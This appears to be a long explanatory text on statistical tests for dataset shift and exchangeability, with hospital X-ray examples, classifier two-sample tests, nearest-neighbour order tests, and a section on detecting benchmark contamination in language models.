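Most classifiers produce a probability for each image, but accuracy depends only on which side of 50% it falls. Suppose the new scanner prints a white mark on 2% of its images and changes nothing else. Of 1,000 held-out images, half of them from the new scanner, about 10 have the mark. A good classifier gives those 10 a probability near 100% of being from the new scanner. It gives the rest probabilities close to 50%, and about half of those predictions are correct. It therefore gets about 10 + 495 = 505 predictions right, for an accuracy of 50.5% and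 a p-value of 0.39. But if the mark had nothing to do with the scanner, the probability that all 10 marked images would be from the new one is about 1 in 1,000. A statistic that gives more weight to confident predictions can detect this shift.

Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, derive such a statistic. Let p(x) be the probability that image x is new, given that it comes from the pooled data. By Bayes' theorem,

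f_new(x) / f_old(x) = (n_old / n_new) × p(x) / (1 − p(x))

where f_new and f_old are the densities of the two distributions and n_new and n_old are the sample sizes. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, and a classic result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, establishes that the most powerful test between two known distributions uses exactly this ratio. The classifier supplies an estimate of p(x), so the hospital can estimate the ratio without estimating either density. Cai and colleagues average its logarithm over one of the samples and obtain the p-value by permutation. They don't hold any data out, which also avoids the cost of splitting.

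They prove that no test has higher power in large samples if the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones everywhere at once, a condition they call "somewhat strong and artificial". In their simulations, tests based on accuracy had less power than the corresponding tests based on probabilities. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) reaches a similar result for Fisher's discriminant when the number of dimensions is fixed. In large samples, a test based on the discriminant's estimated probabilities has the same power as Hotelling's test, while a test based on its accuracy has less.

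A classifier can detect a shift even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as they put the images in roughly the right order. Kim and colleagues note that Jerome Friedman proposed scoring every image with a classifier, then comparing the scores of the old and new images with a one-dimensional test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) also uses ranks. Its false alarm guarantee holds for any score, and its power depends on the AUC, the probability that a random new image scores higher than a random old one.

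### What the classifier shows about the shift

An accuracy of 53% is easier to interpret than a value of MMD². Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest examining the images that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence. If the hospital sorts the new X-rays by their predicted probability of being new, those at the top are the most typical of the shift. A radiologist might see at once that they all have a bright left edge. For a simple classifier, the feature weights give similar information.

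*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses this in a two-stage procedure for comparing driving scenarios. The first stage measures how far a classifier's accuracy exceeds 50%, allowing for sampling error. If the excess is moderate, the second stage smooths the predicted probabilities to find where the scenarios differ. If the excess is very large, the procedure skips the second stage because nearly everything has changed and a local analysis would add little.

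The density ratio also measures how much more common each type of image has become at the hospital. With samples of equal size, an image with an 80% predicted probability of being new belongs to a type that is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common as before. With 9,000 old images and 1,000 new ones, the same 80% implies a ratio of 9 × 4 = 36. These ratios are only as accurate as the predicted probabilities, so an overconfident classifier will exaggerate the ratios.

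One use for the ratio is to retrain a model under covariate shift. If hazy images are four times as common as before, the hospital can give each old hazy image four times the weight in training. Maia Polo and colleagues tried this with two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST alone and applied it to mixtures of the two. Weights from the domain classifier improved its predictions on the mixtures. But reweighting can't help with images unlike any in the old data, because the training set has no similar images to give more weight.

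### Which distribution has changed?

Telling old X-rays from new ones tests only P(X). Maia Polo and colleagues extend the idea to the other kinds of shift in a framework called DetectShift. They train separate domain classifiers on the image, on the diagnosis, and on both together. From each one's density ratio they estimate a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio over the new data and is 0 when the distributions are the same. The conditional distributions then follow by subtraction, because

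KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

In the earlier example of label shift, pneumonia rises from 10% to 30% of patients, while the opacity still appears in 80% of those with pneumonia and 10% of the others. If X records only whether the opacity is present, KL(Y) and KL(X, Y) are both 0.154, so KL(X|Y) is 0. KL(X) is 0.059 because the opacity has become more common. That leaves 0.095 for KL(Y|X), because a patient with an opacity is now more likely to have pneumonia. Pure label shift therefore changes P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X), and it is identified by P(X|Y) staying the same.

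Each divergence needs its own p-value, and the tests differ in what they shuffle and in the data they require:

| Distribution tested | How DetectShift simulates "no change" | Needs new diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) | Shuffles the old/new labels | No |
| P(Y) | Shuffles the old/new labels | Yes |
| P(X, Y) | Shuffles the old/new labels | Yes |
| P(X\|Y) | Shuffles the old/new labels within each diagnosis | Yes |
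| P(Y\|X) | Replaces the new diagnoses with simulated ones | Yes |

Without new diagnoses, the hospital can only test for a shift in P(X) or use the black-box method for P(Y). If diagnoses are scarce, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest first training a domain classifier on unlabelled images. This classifier reduces each image to one number, which a second classifier can use alongside the diagnosis.

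Maia Polo and colleagues tested DetectShift by introducing label shift into two collections of photographs and one of product reviews. Unless the shift was very small, DetectShift detected a change in every distribution it tested except P(X|Y), which is the correct result for label shift. They also applied it to Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, where Y was whether a consumer would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. P(X) drifted from the start, but from February 2020 changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) made up a larger share of the total shift. They speculate that banks' relief measures during the pandemic, such as longer payment periods, caused this.

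### Why P(Y|X) is the hardest to test

The tests in the first four rows of the table keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level, provided that Y takes a limited number of values in the test of P(X|Y). The test of P(Y|X) does so only approximately. It simulates what the new diagnoses would look like if nothing had changed, using a model of how likely each diagnosis is for a given image. Errors in this model can cause false alarms, but Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate exceeds the chosen level by no more than the average distance between the simulated and true distributions of diagnoses.

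No method can remove this difficulty entirely. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that if X is continuous and a test must be valid for every pair of continuous distributions, its power cannot exceed its false alarm rate. Such a test at the 5% level would detect even the most drastic change in diagnostic rules at most 5% of the time. This is because no two X-rays are exactly alike, so the hospital never sees the same image diagnosed under both the old rule and the new one. If near-identical images could have completely different probabilities of pneumonia, any disagreement between the old and new diagnoses could be due to tiny differences between the images. The hospital has to make an assumption that rules this out, for instance that similar images have similar probabilities of pneumonia.

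Lee and colleagues offer two ways to work with such assumptions. One is to test whether knowing the scanner helps predict the diagnosis once the image is known. This is a test of conditional independence, for which many methods already exist. Those methods assume that the number of patients from each scanner is random, but the hospital has fixed it. Lee and colleagues therefore draw a random number of patients from each scanner's sample, leaving a few out.

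The other way is to weight the old data by the density ratio. If hazy images are four times as common in the new data, the hospital gives each old hazy case four times the weight. Once it has done this for every type of image, the old and new image distributions match, and any remaining difference in the joint distribution must come from P(Y|X). For example, if half the old hazy images had a diagnosis of pneumonia and 80% of the new ones do, the relation between image and diagnosis has changed. This approach turns the problem into an ordinary two-sample test, but an inaccurate density ratio can create a difference where there is none.

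### Small batches and unequal samples

A domain classifier is trained to separate two particular samples, so monitoring with one usually means training a new classifier for every batch. Suppose the hospital compares 100 new patients each week with 100 old ones and uses half of each sample for training. That leaves 100 patients for testing, and the classifier would need a true accuracy of about 62% for the test to have 80% power. With the slow permutation test and 999 shuffles, the hospital would also have to train 1,000 classifiers a week. It could reuse last week's classifier on this week's patients, which is valid because the classifier wasn't trained on them, but that classifier may miss a new kind of change.

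Reference data are usually more plentiful than new data, so a classifier can be accurate without detecting any difference between them. With 9,000 old images and 1,000 new ones, a classifier that always answers "old" is right 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore average the accuracy on old images and the accuracy on new ones, so that chance accuracy is always 50%. The classifier may still learn to answer "old" almost every time, even when the scanners differ, because that can be the easiest way to make few mistakes in training.

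The hospital could discard 8,000 old images to balance the samples, but this would waste information. For Hotelling's test, samples of 9,000 and 1,000 are as informative as two samples of 1,800 each. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) proposes dividing the larger sample into blocks about the size of the smaller one, training a classifier on each block paired with the smaller sample, and merging the p-values. The blocks help the classifiers train, and a separate adjustment for the unequal sample sizes controls the false alarm rate.

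### Pretrained embeddings

A large network needs far more than a few hundred images to learn from scratch. One solution is to use a network already trained on a huge general collection to convert each image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The hospital then only has to train a simple classifier on the embeddings. In experiments with photographs and reviews, Maia Polo and colleagues used the pretrained networks VGG-16 for images and XLM-RoBERTa for text, and trained only a logistic regression on the embeddings. The driving procedure described above also trains its classifier on learned representations of the scenarios.

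*ASK-NN* (2026) applies the same idea to text, using a test based on nearest neighbours instead of a trained classifier. It compares human-written texts with texts generated by GPT-4, after converting both into embeddings with a pretrained encoder. Most of the tests it evaluates detected the difference with moderate sample sizes. But the new test's theoretical threshold did not reliably give the intended false alarm rate on real embeddings, so the paper also evaluates a version that computes p-values by shuffling the labels.

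Like any reduction, an embedding can hide a shift. For example, a network trained to recognise everyday objects may give almost the same embedding to an X-ray with a faint haze and one without. Pretraining data can also influence the result. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) avoids this by training a small classifier from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. The classifier measures the gap between two sets of texts as part of a method for finding out whether a language model was trained on one of them.

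### Incidental differences

A domain classifier will use any difference that separates the two samples, however trivial. If the new scanner prints the date in a corner or saves its files in a different format, the classifier can reach an accuracy near 100% without using anything about the patients' lungs. The alarm is correct, because P(X) has changed, but it gives no reason to think that the pneumonia classifier has become less accurate. The date stamp can also hide a more important change. Once the classifier can separate the samples perfectly using the date, a new artefact that looks like fluid can't raise its accuracy.

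Text classifiers can also pick up incidental differences. Even the simplest, which use only the frequency of each word, could separate January's radiology reports from February's by the names of the months. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* uses a GPT-2-style classifier to capture grammar, content and style as well, but a more capable classifier can also find more incidental differences.

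The hospital can reduce the problem by cropping out date stamps and converting all the images to one format before training. It can then look at the images with the highest predicted probabilities, remove any other trivial cue it finds, and train again. It can also run the same procedure on two months of images from the old scanner. If the classifier separates those months just as easily, it may be detecting something other than the new scanner.

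## How can a single dataset be tested for order effects and dependence?

A test can look for order effects and dependence in a single dataset by comparing the data's real order with shuffled ones. Shuffling would destroy the drift in the ageing X-ray detector's data and the long runs in the sticky coin's flips. A two-sample test doesn't suit these examples because neither has a clear boundary between old and new data.

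### The permutation argument

The method is the same as in the two-sample permutation test, except that the hospital shuffles the positions of the images instead of their "old" and "new" labels. It picks a statistic that depends on the order and computes it for the real sequence and for many random shuffles. If the order doesn't matter, the real value should look like the shuffled ones. Its rank among them gives the p-value by the same formula.

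Suppose a hospital receives five images with brightness 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences in brightness between successive images, so a small sum means that neighbouring images are similar. The observed order gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Of the 120 possible orders, only this one and its reverse give a sum that small, so the p-value is 2/120, or 1.7%. The test requires no assumptions about how brightness is distributed.

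### Classical tests for numbers

Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proposed a test of this kind in 1943. Their statistic multiplies each value by the next one and adds up the products, with the last value paired with the first. If neighbours tend to be alike, large values multiply large values and the sum is high compared with shuffled orders. A single extreme image can dominate such a sum, however. Robert Bartels's ratio test, from 1982, avoids this by replacing each value with its rank R among the n observations:

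ratio = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₊₁)² / Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

where R̄ is the average rank. Over all possible orders without ties, the ratio averages exactly 2. A lower value means that neighbours are unusually alike, and a higher one that they are unusually different. The five images above have a ratio of 4/10 = 0.4. In long sequences there is no need to shuffle, because the ratio of an exchangeable sequence roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2/√n.

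For 500 patients on the ageing detector, the ratio would be roughly 0.65. The standard deviation is 0.09, so this is about 15 standard deviations below 2. After 50 patients, the expected ratio is 1.96 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the test has almost no power. For 100 tosses of the sticky coin, the ratio would be about 0.4, which is 8 standard deviations below 2. The test can detect both drift and dependence, but it can't distinguish between them.

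Statisticians usually call these "tests of randomness", but Vovk (2021) points out in *Testing Randomness Online* that they test the weaker assumption of exchangeability. IID data are exchangeable, so the tests' false alarm guarantee covers them too.

### From numbers to images

The classical tests need one number per observation, and an X-ray has thousands. Vovk's solution is to give each observation a nonconformity score, a number that measures how strange it looks among the others. For images with labels, he uses

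αᵢ = (distance from image i to the nearest other image with the same label) / (distance from image i to the nearest image with a different label)

If a handwritten seven is 4 units from the nearest other seven and 8 units from the nearest different digit, it scores 4/8 = 0.5. A seven that looks more like a one might score 2. The hospital could score its X-rays this way, using the diagnosis as the label, and then apply Bartels's test to the scores. Because the scores use the labels, the test can detect some concept shifts. If the hospital adopts a new diagnostic rule in the last month of the data, many of that month's images will closely resemble older images with a different diagnosis, and their scores will rise.

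The scoring must treat all observations symmetrically, so that reordering the images only reorders their scores. Suppose the hospital scored each X-ray by its distance to the most similar *earlier* X-ray. Later images have more images to be compared with, so the scores would fall along the sequence even if nothing had changed, and Bartels's test would raise a false alarm. Training an autoencoder on the first half of the images and scoring all of them by reconstruction error would cause a similar problem, because the network would reconstruct its training images better than the rest.

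With symmetric scoring, if every order of the images is equally probable, then so is every order of the scores, so any valid test of exchangeability remains valid when applied to the scores. Vovk shows that a valid test of IID can become invalid when applied to them. For example, if each of 10,000 IID numbers is scored 1 when it is at least the median of the others and 0 otherwise, exactly half the scores will be 1. An IID sequence of 10,000 0s and 1s has at most a 0.8% chance of containing exactly 5,000 1s, which is the chance for a fair coin. A test that gives a p-value of 1% for an exact half and 100% for anything else is therefore a valid test of IID, but it would give 1% every time on these scores.

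Vovk tried the method on the USPS collection of handwritten digits, which researchers already knew was not IID. Bartels's test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ with ordinary Euclidean distance between the pixels, and 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with tangent distance, which allows for small distortions such as a slight rotation. Obtaining the second value by shuffling would take more than 10¹⁵ shuffles, which is impractical, so the values must rely on a formula for the ratio's distribution. Such formulas are least reliable far out in the tail, and the exact exponents matter less than the fact that both values are tiny. The values also don't show where in the sequence the digits change, though a test that processes the digits one at a time can.

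A program that uses the tangent distance can easily break the symmetry. In the software Vovk used, the distance from one digit to another may differ from the distance back. The formula for the score is still symmetric in the required sense, but efficient programs tend to compute only one distance per pair and use it for both directions. An image's score can then depend on which of the two images came first. Vovk replaced both distances with their average.

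### The nearest-neighbour test

Reducing each image to a strangeness score discards a lot of information. If a file contains 500 images from one scanner followed by 500 from another, and both sets are equally typical, the scores may show no pattern. Cummings, Snorrason and Mueller (2023), in *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors*, instead test whether similar images tend to be close together in the file.

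First they find each image's k most similar images, with k = 10 by default. For each such pair they record the index distance |i − j|, so the 8th and 108th images are 100 apart. The resulting collection of distances is called the foreground distribution. They compare it with the background distribution, which covers all pairs in the dataset. Among N images there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and N − d′ of them are exactly d′ apart, so the share of pairs at most d apart is

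B(d) = Σ 2(N − d′) / (N(N − 1)), summed over d′ = 1 to d

With F(d) for the same share among the pairs of similar images, the test statistic is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap

T = max over d of |F(d) − B(d)|

For example, suppose five images have brightness 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, in that order, and k = 1. Each image's most similar image is next to it in the file, so F(1) = 1. Only 4 of the 10 pairs are adjacent, so B(1) = 0.4 and T = 0.6. With 1,000 images, 19% of all pairs are at most 100 positions apart, so if 40% of similar pairs are that close, T is at least 0.21.

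The usual KS thresholds don't apply here, because they assume independent observations and the pairs overlap. Cummings and colleagues therefore shuffle the positions of the images and recompute T. This takes little compute, because shuffling doesn't change which images are similar, so the program has to find the neighbours only once.

They first tested the method on three kinds of simulated data, each with 1,000 points in two dimensions:

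- **Gradual drift.** The points come from a mixture of ten bell curves, whose centres lie in a 10 × 10 square and move steadily by 2 in each direction.
- **A change in spread.** Halfway through, the standard deviation of every bell curve increases by half, but the centres stay where they are.
- **Dependence.** Each point is drawn around 0.5 times the previous point, plus 0.4 times the one before that, minus 0.9 times the one before that.

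Cummings and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times and shuffled the data to create IID versions. Of the three tests compared, only theirs reliably separated the real data from the shuffled data in every scenario. Ljung–Box, a standard autocorrelation test, did very well on dependence but poorly on the change in spread, which leaves successive points uncorrelated. The change does produce outlying points, nearly all from the second half of the data, and many of their nearest neighbours come from that half too. A method based on PCA did poorly except on dependence. The comparison may understate how well autocorrelation tests can work, because Cummings and colleagues averaged the Ljung–Box p-values over dimensions and time lags, which can dilute one strong result.

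They describe the points in the dependence scenario as identically distributed, but the variance rises early in the sequence. In each dimension, it is 1 for the first three points and 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.9² + 1 = 2.22 for the fourth, and it eventually settles at about 8.6. It gets close to that value within roughly the first hundred points, so dependence is still the main violation in the other nine hundred.

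Next came photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as airplanes. A pretrained network, ResNet-50, converted each image into an embedding, and the test received no class labels. Cummings and colleagues again ran every scenario 50 times:

| Scenario | Images | Resulting p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 10,000 | Spread evenly between 0 and 1 |
| Sorted by class | 10,000 | Low in almost every run |
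| Class proportions drift | 5,000 | Low in almost every run |
| 250 airplanes in a row, otherwise random | 2,500 | Low in almost every run |

Sorting by class is easy to detect. If every image's neighbours belonged to its own class, they would all be within about 1,000 positions of it, compared with 19% of all pairs, so T would be about 0.81. The airplanes are harder to detect because they make up a tenth of the file and about half of their neighbours would be airplanes from elsewhere in the file, so T would be about 0.04.

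After getting a low p-value, an analyst can compute a similar statistic for each image separately and plot it against position. In the last scenario, the plot dipped clearly at the airplanes. Cummings and colleagues warn against just shuffling the data to remove the problem, since future data may still look different. If the distribution is drifting, they recommend testing a model on the most recent data instead of a random split.

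### How precise are its p-values?

Cummings and colleagues used only 25 shuffles for each result. With the standard formula, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/26, or about 3.8%, so a result can be significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

Their test can nevertheless report much smaller p-values. The version distributed by Cleanlab, the software company where they developed the method, places a small bell curve on each of the 25 shuffled values of T, averages the curves, and reports the area beyond the real value as the p-value. By default, each curve's standard deviation is about half that of the shuffled values. Suppose the shuffled values have a standard deviation of 0.002 and a maximum of 0.014, and the real value is 0.018. The real value is then 3.8 of the curves' standard deviations above the maximum, and the reported p-value is about 3 in a million. But the shuffles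 show only that the real value was the largest of 26, and the rest of the apparent precision comes from assuming that the tail of the distribution has the shape of a bell curve.

The smoothed p-value also lacks the standard formula's exact guarantee on false alarms, but its values were evenly spread on randomly ordered photographs, which suggests that it works well enough in ordinary use. A hospital that needs a p-value as low as 0.1% can run 999 shuffles.

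### What each statistic misses

An order test can detect only patterns that affect its statistic. The table compares three tests on 1,000 X-rays. The middle column uses a simple nonconformity score, the distance from the median brightness.

| What happens to the X-rays | Bartels's test on brightness | Bartels's test on the scores | Nearest-neighbour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness drifts steadily | Detects | Detects | Detects |
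| Brightness becomes more variable halfway | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| First half dark, second half equally far above the median | Detects | Misses | Detects |
| Dark and bright images alternate | Detects, if high ratios count | Misses | Misses |
| Somebody has shuffled the file | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The fourth row could arise if the hospital alternated patients between two scanners. Every image's neighbours would then be an even number of positions away. But even distances have almost the same distribution as all distances, so T would be only about 0.002, too small to distinguish from random variation.

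No choice of statistic helps in the last row, because shuffling makes any dataset exchangeable, even one with four images from every exam or one collected entirely on a faulty scanner. The nearest-neighbour test also uses only features, so it can't detect a change in diagnoses if the images stay the same.

### Detecting benchmark leakage

The permutation argument can also help check whether a language model was trained on the questions used to test it. Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. If a benchmark was in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score will then overstate its ability. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) shows how to look for evidence of this contamination without access to the training data, which developers often keep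 secret.

An auditor can use the order of a benchmark's questions to test whether a language model was trained on it. The auditor joins the questions in their published order, records the log probability that the model assigns to the resulting text, and repeats this for shuffled orders. If the benchmark is exchangeable and the model never encountered it, the published order should not tend to receive a higher probability than the shuffled ones. If the published order's probability is significantly higher, the model has probably been trained on the file. Exchangeability is an assumption in this test, and the null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark.

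The basic version of the test ranks the published order among the shuffled ones, so a very small p-value requires a huge number of shuffles. To avoid this, Oren and colleagues divide the file into blocks called shards. For 1,000 questions in 50 shards, they shuffle the 20 questions within each shard and subtract the shuffled orders' average log probability from the published order's log probability. A t-test then checks whether the 50 differences average more than 0. If their average is 0.8 and their standard deviation is 2, for example, then t = 0.8 / (2/√50) = 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.3%. In their experiments, using more than 25 shuffles per shard helped little, whereas the basic test with 25 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 3.8%. However, the sharded test's guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of shards, and its proof assumes that the questions are IID.

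To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, which they had shuffled to make them exchangeable. For the three benchmarks that appeared once in the training data, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test missed all three. For the seven that appeared at least ten times, the p-values were 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

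They then audited four public models and found little evidence of leakage. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, against a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0018 for the 28 comparisons. They infer from the other results that the models are unlikely to have been trained on most of these benchmarks more than two to ten times. This assumes that the audited models memorise order about as well as their own small model did.

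The test can also raise a false alarm if the published order is meaningful. As a control, Oren and colleagues tested BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers, so its training data can't have included the benchmarks. On MMLU, a benchmark of 57 files on different subjects, the test flagged 14 files for either BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. They suspected that those files weren't exchangeable and excluded them. They recommend shuffling a benchmark before publishing it and stating that it was shuffled.

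### Later evidence on the leakage test

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, applied the test to seven models and seven benchmarks, and it raised an alarm for 45 of the 49 combinations. At their threshold of 0.13%, fewer than one alarm would be expected by chance. But they report no control like BioMedLM, so they can't rule out that the order of the files was meaningful. XQuAD, for example, has several questions about each paragraph, and a model that wasn't trained on the file may still assign a higher probability to an order that keeps those questions together. The 45 alarms are therefore weak evidence of leakage.

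The test can also miss known contamination. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 on known portions of six benchmarks. Contamination should produce a low p-value, but the p-value was 0.81 after they trained the model on all of the MMLU test data they used. For BIG-Bench Hard, the p-value rose from 0.00 before they trained the model on it to 0.10 afterwards.

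However, their version of the test was weak because it split 100 questions into 10 shards of only 10 each. They had also replaced the original answers with longer worked solutions and grouped the questions in fours, so the model never saw the published file as a whole. The result shows that the test can miss leakage in the later stages of training, where developers often rewrite the data, but it is less relevant to the exact copies that Oren and colleagues designed the test for. *DyePack* (2025) likewise describes the test as limited to leakage during pretraining, the first and largest stage. It adds that the test fails if the developer shuffled the questions, and that outsiders can't get the probabilities the test requires from many models.

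Other detectors avoid the assumption about order but can be unreliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated three of them on 25 models and found that only 201 of 335 results were correct. One of the three compares the suspect questions with a reference set that the model has never seen, and it raises false alarms when the two sets come from different distributions. The order test doesn't need a separate reference set, because it compares the benchmark with shuffled versions of itself.

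Some researchers have nevertheless taken the lack of an alarm as evidence that a model is clean. For an experiment in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed uncontaminated models. They started with 14 and kept the 10 that neither the order test nor two other detectors flagged on any of five benchmarks. The evidence was better for one benchmark, which was too recent for the models to have seen, but a model trained on a single copy of any of the other four could easily have passed the order test.

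Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, propose estimating a detector's power before using it. They study detectors that give each question a score and compare averages. If a model has seen a fraction α of the questions, and the average scores of seen and unseen questions differ by e standard deviations, then a test at the 5% level needs about

m = (2.486 / (αe))²

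questions for a power of 80%. With e = 0.5, that is about 100 questions if the model has seen half of the benchmark, and about 2,500 if it has seen a tenth. In their experiments this formula proved unreliable at the small sample sizes it recommended, so they suggest simulating the actual test on questions that the model is known to have seen or not seen.

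## Is testing for a shift the same as testing the IID assumption?

Testing for a shift and testing for exchangeability have different null hypotheses, so the same data can violate one and not the other. A two-sample test compares old data with new and assumes independence within each sample, while an order test checks whether the order of a single sequence matters. Vovk, Petej and colleagues point out in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) that existing work on detecting dataset shift in machine learning does not test the IID assumption directly.

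### Four cases

A hospital using an order test must also decide which data to include. It can test the new X-rays alone, or append them to the old X-rays and test the combined sequence. The table compares these options, assuming that each test uses a suitable statistic and has enough data.

| What has happened | Two-sample test, old against new | Order test, new data alone | Order test, old and new joined |
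|---|---|---|---|
| A new scanner replaces the old one on the day of deployment | Detects | Misses | Detects |
| Successive images are correlated, but the distribution is constant | Has no shift to find, but often raises a false alarm | Detects | Detects |
| Patients follow a weekly cycle, and both samples cover whole weeks | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| The new data are a shuffled file from the wrong population | Detects | Misses | Detects |

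In the first row, the new images are IID among themselves, so an order test on them alone has no violation to detect. Exchangeability fails only when the new images follow the old ones in a single sequence. Vovk and colleagues created this situation with wine data. They trained models on white wines, then ran an order test on 1,000 other white wines followed by 1,000 red ones, with each group in random order. The test raised an alarm among the red wines in the vast majority of runs.

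For the weekly cycle, suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia on weekdays and 40% at weekends, with equal numbers of patients each day. Every whole week then has the same overall share, 18.6%, so two four-week samples will match. An order test can detect the cycle because the weekend patients come in clusters. If the reference sample contained only weekdays, however, the two-sample test would detect a difference even though nothing at the hospital had changed. Similarly, with a yearly cycle, a four-week sample from January compared with one from July looks just like the clean switch in the first row.

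The case in the last row could arise if a supplier mistakenly sent the hospital a shuffled file of children's X-rays. The file is exchangeable, so only a comparison with the hospital's own patients can reveal the error. The joined test works here because the old images come first. If somebody shuffled the two files together, the test would not detect the difference between them.

The joined test detects the problem in all four rows but doesn't identify which problem it is. The hospital can narrow this down by also running an order test on each part. If both parts pass and the joined sequence fails, the most likely explanation is a change at the boundary.

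### False alarms from dependence

Suppose the scanner's brightness varies slowly around a constant average as the room warms and cools. Each image's brightness has a correlation of 0.5 with the next image's, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on. The correlation between neighbours is the lag-one autocorrelation, ρ. The hospital compares the average brightness of two separate batches using a t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its standard error. At the 5% level, with reasonably large samples, the test raises an alarm when the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

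The usual standard error assumes independent images. With this kind of dependence, the variance of each average is larger by a factor of

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) = 1.5 / 0.5 = 3

The true standard error is therefore √3, or 1.73, times the one the test uses. The test should raise an alarm only when the difference reaches 1.96 true standard errors, but it does so at 1.96 / 1.73 = 1.13, and chance alone produces a difference that large 26% of the time.

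Hounyo and Kim (2025), in *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence*, found similar results in simulations. With an autocorrelation of 0.5 and equal true averages, the nominal 5% test raised a false alarm 28.1% of the time with 30 observations in each sample, 26.8% with 50 and 24.8% with 100. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because the variance is still inflated by a factor of 3. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, as in the sticky coin, the false alarm rate was about 53%. Negative autocorrelation has the opposite effect. At −0.5, the variance falls to a third and the false alarm rate to about 0.07%, so the test also has less power to detect small shifts.

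A permutation test doesn't help either. Slow fluctuations in the data can push one batch's average up and the other's down. Shuffling spreads the high and low values evenly over both batches, which brings their averages closer together and makes the original difference look unusually large. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) describes this problem for kernel tests such as MMD. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) found that a permutation test's false alarm rate rose far above 5% as dependence increased. That test looked for interactions among three series rather than a difference between two samples, but shuffling destroyed the dependence in the same way.

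The permutation test correctly rejected the hypothesis that the pooled images are exchangeable, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the distribution has changed.

Both of these kernel papers replace shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which simulates the null hypothesis using random weights that change gradually along the series, so that neighbouring values stay related. Hounyo and Kim take a similar approach and also offer a corrected t-test, which estimates the variance from the slow waves in the data. The corrected test's false alarm rate was between 4.8% and 5.5% at an autocorrelation of 0.5. It still failed under very strong dependence, with a rate of 40% for 30 observations and 16% for 100 at an autocorrelation of 0.95.

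Correcting for dependence can change the conclusion on real data. In Hounyo and Kim's two applications, one on working from home and one on the US economy, several differences looked strongly significant until Hounyo and Kim made this correction. Afterward, neither average unemployment nor average inflation differed significantly at the 5% level between the periods before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The averages may still have changed, since a long autocorrelated series, like the sticky coin's tosses, can carry little information.

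### Can the IID assumption itself be tested?

Exchangeability is weaker than IID, so some sequences pass every order test without being IID. Suppose somebody has two coins, one that lands heads 70% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. They pick one at random and toss it 1,000 times without saying which.

Before the first toss, each toss has a 50% probability of landing heads. If the first lands heads, the coin is probably the 70% one, and the probability that the second also lands heads rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The tosses are therefore dependent, so the sequence is not IID, but it is exchangeable. For example, two heads and a tail have probability (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) / 2 = 0.105 in any order.

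No test can detect this dependence from one sequence. If the 70% coin was picked, the record has about 700 heads in no particular order, just as it would for 1,000 IID tosses of that coin. A valid test of IID at the 5% level must raise an alarm at most 5% of the time for either coin. Since the sequence always comes from one of the two coins, the test's power to detect the dependence is the average of the two alarm rates, which is also at most 5%.

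In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to every mixture of IID coins and call it "futile" to test IID against exchangeable alternatives. They also warn against confusing the example with one where somebody picks a coin again before each toss. Those tosses are IID, with about 500 heads in 1,000.

The sticky coin is different because its dependence shows up within a single sequence, as long runs. Ramdas and colleagues prove that if each toss depends only on a fixed number of previous ones, the sequence can be exchangeable only if it is IID or constant. For such sequences, a test of exchangeability misses almost nothing that a test of IID could find. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (Saha and Ramdas, 2023) gives a test of exchangeability that is certain to detect dependence on the previous toss eventually, outside a few extreme cases.

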